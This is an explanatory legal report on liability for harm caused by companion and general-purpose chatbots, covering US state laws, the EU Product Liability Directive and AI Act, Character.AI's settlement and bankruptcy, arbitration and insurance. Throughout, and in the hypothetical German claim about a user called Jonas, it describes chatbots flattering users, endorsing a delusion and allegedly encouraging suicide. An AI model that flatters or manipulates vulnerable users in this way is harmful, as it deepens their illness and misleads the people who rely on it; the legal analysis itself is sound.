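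The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws he considers burdensome, as Nelson Mullins notes. A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, so SB 243 remains in force unless a court or Congress overturns it. In the order, Trump also called for a federal law that would override many state AI rules but leave lawful child safety protections alone. That exception would help Adam's Law more than it would help SB 243's protections for adults.

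*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also displace state AI laws. For plaintiffs, the most important question is how much state law it would displace. If it replaced only statutes written for AI, families could still sue for negligence. If it also displaced negligence and product liability claims and gave families no right to sue under federal law, they could be worse off despite the new duty of care.

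Companies have a fair complaint about conflicting state rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. This would be a stronger argument for overriding state law if Congress had already passed adequate protections.

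### Free speech challenges

No court challenge to a companion chatbot law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case is NetChoice's lawsuit against New York, which the trade group filed on November 13 over a law that requires mental health warnings on social media platforms. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, presents the warnings as the state forcing websites to speak for it. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

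A notice that a chatbot is an AI should be much easier to defend, because it states an undisputed fact. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. SB 243 also requires companies to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is closer to an opinion and so more open to legal challenge.

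New York's 2026 law is the most vulnerable to legal challenge because it restricts what a chatbot can write to a minor. It bars the chatbot from presenting replies as its "personal opinions" or playing a fictional human character. Read literally, that would stop a history class from interviewing a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a state's attempt to keep violent games from children, and a judge who considers chatbot output to be speech may treat this law the same way. A company challenging the law could also argue that the term "flattery" is too vague. Even if it won on those points, the bans on encouraging suicide and on sexual content could survive, because the law lets a court strike out one part and keep the rest.

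The age checks raise a separate concern because adults would have to prove their age to get an unrestricted chatbot. To limit the intrusion, New York requires companies to offer more than one method of proving age, including at least one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information afterward. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* will help the state defend checks aimed at sexual content, but it gives less support to checks that adults must pass before a chatbot can remember their problems.

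### Do the required measures work?

There is little evidence that any of these laws has prevented an injury, because they are too new. Some of the measures they require have much more research behind them than others.

The evidence for reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is weak. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, knowing this did not protect people from flattery. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that frequent reminders might hurt isolated users by stressing that their only confidant isn't real. A disclosure still helps someone who believes a human is typing, but most people who confide in ChatGPT know that it is software.

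The break reminders come too late for many users. Adam Raine allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. SB 243 would have given him only one reminder a day if he had spent that time in one sitting, and possibly none if he had spread it over several conversations.

Crisis referrals have better evidence behind them, and their wording appears to matter. In a 2019 randomized trial on a peer support app, software detected users in crisis and showed some of them a short message addressing common worries about contacting a helpline. Those users were 23 percent more likely to report using a crisis service than users who got an ordinary referral. The trial didn't show whether the message prevented suicides, and a chatbot must first detect that someone needs help. In October 2026, when both states already required referral protocols, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that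 ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct simulated teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

In some families, alerting parents could help more than providing a phone number. But alerts could also endanger a teenager whose parents are the cause of the distress, or lead other teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a related objection to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Strict rules for well-known chatbots may also push some teenagers toward obscure apps that ignore the law.

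From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires each company to report annually how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous year. These totals will be hard to interpret on their own. If a company's total doubles, its chatbot may have become better at detecting danger, more people may have been in danger, or the software may be sending more false alarms. To tell these explanations apart, the state would also need to know how many people used the chatbot, how many crises it missed and how many users contacted the helpline, but SB 243 doesn't require companies to report those figures.

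## How does European law assign responsibility?

The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product, so strict liability applies to it. American judges are still divided over whether software is a product. The new rules cover products first supplied in the European Union after December 8, 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

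The EU's 27 member states must each write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on October 8, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four countries have therefore finished, and a few others may have done so in the autumn. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules.

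### A claim in Germany

Suppose that Jonas, a 34-year-old in Berlin, starts using an American company's general-purpose chatbot in March 2027. He begins to suspect that his neighbors are spying on him. The chatbot agrees, and over four months it helps him interpret noises and parked cars as proof. He quits his job, spends six weeks in a psychiatric hospital, and then sues the developer under Germany's new law.

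A European claimant has an advantage over a Californian one, who would first have to argue that a chatbot is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes recitals, an explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret it. These confirm that software is a product even if people use it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. The developer also couldn't use Section 230 or the First Amendment as a defense. EU law does protect online services that host other people's posts, but that protection would be hard to apply to text that the developer's model generated.

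The directive might not cover Jonas's claim, because the chatbot may have been on sale in Europe since before December 2026. However, an update that substantially modifies a product can make it a new product under the directive. The update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a danger. Jonas would argue that a new model meets this test. The developer would have to argue that the model was only a routine update, despite having advertised it as a breakthrough. If the developer won that argument, Jonas would have to rely on the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

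Jonas's injury is easier to fit within the law. The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and the recitals add that a doctor must have certified the damage and that it must affect the person's general state of health. A psychosis treated in a hospital should qualify. Loneliness or dependence on a chatbot probably would not, unless it amounted to a diagnosable disorder. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), notes that German courts already accepted psychological injuries of this kind. On this point Jonas is at least as well placed as a Californian, since American courts are cautious about compensating emotional harm.

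### What makes the chatbot defective?

A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, or less safe than the law requires. The judge asks what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter that Jonas trusted the chatbot. The test resembles California's consumer expectations test, but California law uses a separate test for technical disputes and the directive does not.

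The judge must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need, and whether it keeps learning after release. OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, so a developer could hardly call a user like Jonas unforeseeable. The developer also could not avoid liability by saying that nobody predicted what the model would write. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

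A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not protect the developer either, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But Jonas couldn't win merely by showing that a later model flatters less, because a better product or update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

The directive also addresses software that becomes dangerous long after someone buys it. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defense if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the chatbot down.

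OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how the rule would work. If the company released a similar update in Europe in 2027, it could not defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT was safe when it first went on sale. If it found a flaw but waited months to fix it, the lack of a fix could also make the product defective. According to the recitals, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that fails to supply a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm.

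### Evidence and presumptions

Like a plaintiff in California, Jonas has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results on sycophancy. It can also require the developer to present complex evidence in a form he can understand, which may mean compiling a new document. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

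This is a major change for countries where parties rarely have to hand over their own documents, but it is much narrower than American discovery. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The German government expects claimants to request disclosure in about 1,000 product liability cases a year, and estimates that each request will take a company roughly 40 minutes. That may be realistic for a simple product such as a toaster, but disclosing the internal history of a reward signal would take far longer, and a judge who shared the government's expectations might refuse to order it. This puts Jonas at a disadvantage compared with the Raines, whose lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath.

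He may make up some of the difference through other presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes, the example in the recitals. A chatbot that suddenly urged a user to kill himself might count as an obvious malfunction, but four months of agreeing with Jonas probably wouldn't. The court also presumes causation once a defect is established and the damage is typical of it. Under the recitals, judges should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. There are none yet for chatbots, so this presumption will help later claimants more than the earliest ones.

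The most useful presumption for Jonas applies if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes his case excessively difficult to prove. He then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. He would not have to explain how the AI system works to rely on this presumption. The developer can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

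German judges start from a much stricter standard of proof than California's, so this rule may be less generous than it sounds. They normally have to be convinced to a degree of certainty that leaves little practical room for doubt, while a California plaintiff only needs to show that something is more likely true than not.

Suppose experts agree that the chatbot's flattery tripled the risk of psychosis for someone in Jonas's condition. As in the Raines example, there is then a 67 percent chance that it caused his illness. That would be enough in California, but probably not under the ordinary German standard, because there is a one in three chance that he would have become ill anyway. With the presumption, Jonas should have to prove roughly what a Californian would, and the developer would then have to disprove the link. If the flattery raised the risk by only half, the chance would be 33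 percent, and he would probably lose in both places. The directive does not define "likely" as a number, so courts may disagree about borderline cases. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

### Defenses and compensation

The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Finland excludes this defense, but Germany keeps it for most products. The defense would be of little help to the developer against Jonas, since OpenAI publicly described the dangers of sycophancy in 2025, two years before he began using a chatbot.

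User agreements also protect companies less, because no contract term can limit or exclude their liability under the directive. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because someone else also contributed to the harm. In the earlier example of a $10 million award, with the user and outsiders each 20 percent at fault, the California company owed $6.4 million. Under the directive it would owe $8 million, which is everything except the user's share.

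European courts would seldom award anything near $10 million, though. The directive covers all financial losses but lets each country decide whether and how to compensate suffering. Germany has no punitive damages or civil juries, and its courts use about €10,000 as a guideline for a close relative's grief. The losing side usually pays both sides' legal costs, and German law restricts fees that depend on winning. A family like the Raines might have a stronger legal claim in Berlin than in San Francisco but find it too risky to bring. EU law allows consumer groups to sue on behalf of many people, which may be a more practical way to use the directive.

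### Is bad advice a defect?

Jonas could still lose on a point similar to the one in *Winter*, the American mushroom case. The Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* published a column recommending a horseradish treatment. According to Lakshmisri's *Consumer protection inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product*, the column told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for "hours" instead of "minutes". A reader followed the advice and was injured. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the newspaper was not a defective product, in a ruling summarized in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

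The judges reasoned that the advice was a service, unrelated to the printed paper. It was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics, and only those can make a product defective. The reader could still rely on other kinds of liability law, such as negligence. *Krone* interpreted the 1985 directive, but the new recitals contain a similar limit. In them, the European Parliament and Council state that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The German government repeated this in the notes to its bill. A developer will surely argue that a chatbot's reply is information too.

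Jonas can persuasively answer that the way a chatbot responds to users is an inherent characteristic, because a chatbot exists to produce replies. A newspaper would be the same physical object without the horseradish column. A chatbot also differs from an e-book, which is a fixed work that someone else wrote. The chatbot's software generated the words that hurt Jonas, and the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs.

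The recitals also sometimes treat information as part of a product. For example, they count the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system, so wrong data could make the system defective. This resembles the exception American courts made for aeronautical charts. A chatbot's schedule for reducing a medication would fit that exception fairly well.

Jonas should also describe the defect as a tendency to endorse whatever a user believes, and use the replies about his neighbors as evidence. A single false statement about horseradish would be much closer to *Krone*. A court would probably accept the distinction, but this is far from certain. A national judge can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Until that court answers, developers have a serious defense in cases where the chatbot's words caused the harm.

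### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It governs companies' conduct but does not give an injured person a right to damages. Legislators amended its timetable in July 2026, mainly by postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue |
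| Duties on general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties on high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Quitting a job because of a delusion fed by a chatbot's flattery could meet the last two conditions. The developer would deny that the flattery was a purposeful technique, but the European Commission's guidelines from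 February 2025 suggest that this defence might fail, because a system can learn manipulative methods from human feedback even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines don't bind courts, and ordinary flattery seems too mild for a ban with such high fines.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies when a system exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, distorts the person's behavior, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a purposeful technique. The ban would suit a case about a 15-year-old or a user with a known mental illness, but loneliness alone may not count as a vulnerability. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a chatbot company under either ban.

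The disclosure rule would not have helped Jonas, who knew he was talking to software. Developers don't have to disclose this if it is obvious to a reasonably attentive person.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks to examine. But the code is mainly concerned with manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a company could follow it without studying how its model responds to one troubled user over several months.

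The postponement of the high-risk rules matters little here, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, even if many people use it as a therapist. The AI Act could still help Jonas indirectly. If he proved that the chatbot broke one of its bans, and that the ban was meant to prevent his kind of injury, the court could treat that as a breach of a mandatory safety rule and presume that the chatbot was defective.

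### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over a company's carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

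Its absence matters most when product liability does not apply. If a court decides that the chatbot's replies to Jonas were only information, he will have to prove negligence under German law without the new presumptions. Someone whose chatbot ruins a legal settlement gets nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because it excludes purely financial losses. The directive also generally doesn't cover a company, such as a clinic, that uses a chatbot to provide a service but didn't make or sell it. Each member state has its own rules for these cases. The old proposal would have only partly filled this gap, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and most chatbots are not high-risk.

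Some legislators want to try again. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps and the case for new rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But the centrist parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about whether to revive the liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". European law already makes the charger's manufacturer pay. It is harder to assign responsibility when an AI system costs someone money or gives advice that a court won't treat as part of a product.

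### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority imposed the best-known European penalty over a companion chatbot. The American company Luka makes the chatbot, Replika, which offers users a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

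The authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, did not explain its practices adequately, and had no effective age checks. It did not find that Replika had made anyone ill. Privacy law still gives regulators a practical way to act against companion chatbots, because they depend on collecting intimate details. A regulator can demand age checks without first resolving the scientific dispute about whether these chatbots cause harm. But a company could meet all of the authority's objections and still sell a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say.

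### The United Kingdom and China

The UK left the EU before the new directive was adopted and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old one. The act covers goods and electricity, so software supplied over the internet probably isn't a product under it. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the act. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A user in Belfast could therefore have a product liability claim that a user in Liverpool lacks.

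Britain relies more on its communications regulator, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The act was written mainly for social media and search engines and left out some chatbots that only talk to one user at a time. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the act's rules on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those rules could cover the worst replies alleged in the American lawsuits, but they would do little to prevent flattery, which is legal.

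China has gone further in regulating the relationship between a chatbot and its user. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. It also required a human employee to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

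Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law requires a human to take over the conversation. Doing so might have helped Adam Raine, but it also requires the company to monitor intimate conversations closely. Such monitoring is more dangerous in China, where the same regulator censors political speech and the draft also banned content that threatened national security.

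## Who can be made to pay?

Whichever country's law applies, an injured user has to decide whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another built an app around it and a third supplied money or computers. The user needs a defendant that did enough to be liable, is under the court's jurisdiction and can pay damages.

### The app maker and the model developer

The app maker is usually the easiest to hold liable because it sells the finished product and deals with the user directly. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake, and the ruling did not depend on who had built the software.

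A developer that supplies only the model is more like a company that makes brakes for someone else's cars. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A developer that only sells access through its API could argue that neither condition applies. But in Cantor and colleagues' tests, models gave riskier answers about suicide through APIs, so a plaintiff could argue that the component lacked protection its maker knew how to provide. The developer would answer that a hospital or research team may need such replies, and that each customer should add safeguards to suit its users.

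Contracts often shift the cost of lawsuits toward the app maker. OpenAI's standard business terms have required customers to cover its losses if someone sues over an app they built on its models. Those terms don't bind the injured user, who can still sue OpenAI, and OpenAI is unlikely to recover much from a startup with no money.

How much a developer owes also depends on whether the chatbot is a product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the same supply chain can't divide an award for an injury from one defective product. A developer held strictly liable might therefore have to pay the whole award if the app maker is bankrupt. In a negligence case, it would owe only its own share of losses such as grief.

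### Google's part in Character.AI

Plaintiffs named Google as a defendant after a 2024 deal worth about $2.7 billion, under which Character.AI's founders returned to Google, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The deal cannot have contributed to Sewell Setzer's death, which happened just over five months earlier, so Garcia had to rely on what Google did before then. She alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, that Google had thought their earlier chatbot too risky to release, and that it later supplied computing power to Character.AI.

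Judge Conway let two theories against Google go forward. To treat Google as a component maker, Garcia had to allege that it substantially participated in integrating its technology into Character.AI. To treat it as an aider and abettor, she had to allege that it knew Character Technologies was doing wrong and gave it substantial help. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a summary by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, describes the alleged help as significant assistance in launching the business and keeping it going. No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In December 2024, Google's spokesman said Google and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies" and denied that Google had ever helped design or manage Character.AI's model, according to a Verge report reproduced by TechYes (2024).

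There is a serious argument against extending liability to companies that supply computing power. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting ISIS supporters use services that were open to everyone. If renting out computers made a cloud company liable for its customers' products, it would have to inspect the products of thousands of customers. A cloud company may also know that chatbots can be dangerous without knowing that a particular customer is selling a defective one. A claim based on computing power alone would have been weak, but Garcia's was stronger because it combined the origin of the technology, Google's alleged knowledge of its dangers and Google's later help.

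Ordinary investors are even safer, because shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. To hold an investor liable, a plaintiff has to show that the investor took part in the wrongdoing. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, did so by approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.

### Founders and chief executives

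Executives are liable for wrongs they personally commit, order or approve, but not for everything their company does wrong. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a condominium board told a resident to remove the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary, and an intruder then attacked her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally because they allegedly knew of the danger and still left her without lights.

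The claims against Sam Altman follow the same reasoning. The Raines accuse him of personally bringing forward GPT-4o's release over the objections of safety staff, and Florida accuses him of deciding which features ChatGPT would have. The plaintiffs will need evidence, such as emails, that he knew of a danger to users and went ahead. Setting an early release date proves little, since chief executives routinely do that. Holding executives personally liable could also lead them to avoid hearing about safety problems.

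Suing Altman probably adds pressure without increasing what plaintiffs can collect, because companies usually cover their executives' legal costs and damages. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, may be more likely to have to pay themselves now that their old company is bankrupt, unless Google has agreed to cover them.

In Garcia's case, the founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they lacked a relevant connection with the state. Tech Justice Law Project reports that Judge Conway kept them in the case because of their personal involvement in the product. The founders renewed their motions to dismiss, which Garcia's lawyers were still opposing in September 2025. The suit appears to have settled before the court made a final decision on the question. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) has also named both founders as defendants, so a Kentucky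 judge may have to decide how far they are personally responsible.

### The January 2026 settlement

Google and Character Technologies told several federal courts on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed to settle, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The agreement covered five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The families had sued in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings and no details of the terms, so the public doesn't know what the families received or how the companies split the cost.

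No appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on Google and the founders. The rulings remain one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and Google can make all its arguments again in the next case. The settlement did not stop new claims against Character.AI. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026) announced another suit in August, alleging injuries including addiction, depression and self-harm.

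### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

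Character.ai's computing and staff costs would probably have bankrupted it even without lawsuits. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a declaration by the chief executive, and Bot Mutiny summarizes the figures. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost at least $4.2 million a month on these costs alone.

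If an AI developer files for bankruptcy, injury suits against it are automatically paused, though claims against other defendants usually are not. A state can continue an enforcement suit like Kentucky's, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Injured users become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders, the costs of the case and certain debts the law puts first have been paid.

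Character.ai may not have much left to pay claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

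If he approves them, they should bring in up to $44.7 million in cash. Suppose, with invented figures, that $25 million goes to creditors with priority and that unsecured claims total $197 million. Each unsecured creditor would receive

($44.7 million − $25 million) / $197 million = 10 cents per dollar.

A family with a claim worth $10 million would get $1 million, plus anything it could recover from the company's insurance.

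The family probably couldn't collect the rest from the buyer. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In the *Trans World Airlines* case (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let a buyer take over an airline free of employees' discrimination claims. The buyer will still be responsible for how it runs the chatbot after the sale. A person who never received fair notice of the bankruptcy may have an argument for suing the buyer over an injury from before the sale.

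Bankruptcy protects Google and the founders much less than it protects Character.AI. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan could not free the opioid maker's former owners from claims without the claimants' consent. An injured Character.AI user therefore has a strong financial reason to sue Google, even though the claim against it is harder to prove.

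### What the states want from the sale

Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case on October 14, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They concentrated on current and future users rather than compensation for people already hurt. The conditions, listed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), include:

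- age checks that don't rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- limits on open-ended chats with minors, and safeguards for users in crisis
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training on users' chats beyond what they or their parents validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this. The states had tried and failed to negotiate binding terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

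In November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale itself. The proposed terms would not require a buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company responded on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform and would receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. This promise may leave out many children. The states believe Character.AI recorded many minors as adults because it lacked proper age checks until 2025.

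The chats are also evidence. If users can delete their data, the court will need to preserve the logs of anyone who may have a claim.

### Arbitration and liability caps

A user agreement can keep a claim away from a jury or limit the damages a user can recover. OpenAI and Character Technologies have both used terms that send most American users' disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it is usually confidential and creates no precedent, and courts can seldom correct an arbitrator's mistakes.

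OpenAI's consumer terms have also capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Adam Raine allegedly subscribed from at least January 2025 until he died that April. Four months at $20 a month would be $80, so the cap would be $100.

A California court is unlikely to apply such a cap to a death caused by a defective product. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to escape strict liability. California companies also generally can't use a contract to avoid liability for fraud, deliberate injury or gross negligence. The cap is most likely to hold against a claim of ordinary negligence in providing a service, which gives OpenAI another reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service.

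Most states also let minors disown a contract before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. But in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an arbitrator, not a judge, must decide whether a child's age lets her escape an agreement to arbitrate.

At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified, a Texas mother said that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, and had argued that those terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied telling her that its liability was capped at $100. No published ruling appears to decide whether a chatbot company's liability cap applies to a claim for injury or death.

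Parents who sue over their own loss are in a better position to avoid arbitration. In California, an arbitration agreement that only the person who died accepted generally doesn't bind the family's wrongful death claim.

### Insurers and investors

Many small companies could pay a large award only through insurance, and insurers are becoming wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury caused by generative AI from a general liability policy. An app maker that renews its policy without reading it closely could find it has no cover for a suit over a user's suicide.

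Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving at once. Suppose that 1,000 app makers each have a 1 percent chance of a $5 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $50 million. If all the apps use the same model, and the claims would all come from one bad update, the average cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other.

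Even large developers may have too little insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI's insurance could pay for many wrongful death awards, but Oregon alone is demanding almost seven times as much. Liability policies also usually cover accidents, so an insurer may refuse to pay if plaintiffs prove that a company deliberately designed its chatbot to make people dependent.

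Public companies must tell investors about important legal risks, but they tend to do so vaguely. Microsoft's annual reports, for example, warn that harmful AI output could lead to legal liability. Under American accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so investors learn little about the odds of losing until late in a case. Bidders for Character.AI may have learned more than investors usually do. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the company gave them information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble, so they knew more than the bankruptcy court did.

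### Models that anyone can download

To save money, Character.AI eventually switched from its own models to open-weight models that it trained further, according to the chief executive's declaration. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers and alter it.

If a company builds an app on such a model, an injured user can sue that company as usual. But when someone downloads the model and talks to it at home, there is no app maker or subscription, and the only record of the conversation may be on the user's own computer. The developer can't detect a crisis or withdraw a faulty version. The user also loses any safeguards that companies add around a model.

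The original developer is then the most obvious defendant, but it has several good defenses. Strict liability covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially, so it probably doesn't reach a volunteer who gives a model away. A company that publishes weights to attract customers is a more debatable case. The developer could also blame whoever altered the model, although removing safeguards is common enough for a developer to foresee it. A website that only hosts the file has a good Section 230 defense, because someone else supplied the file.

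The EU's new Product Liability Directive similarly excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

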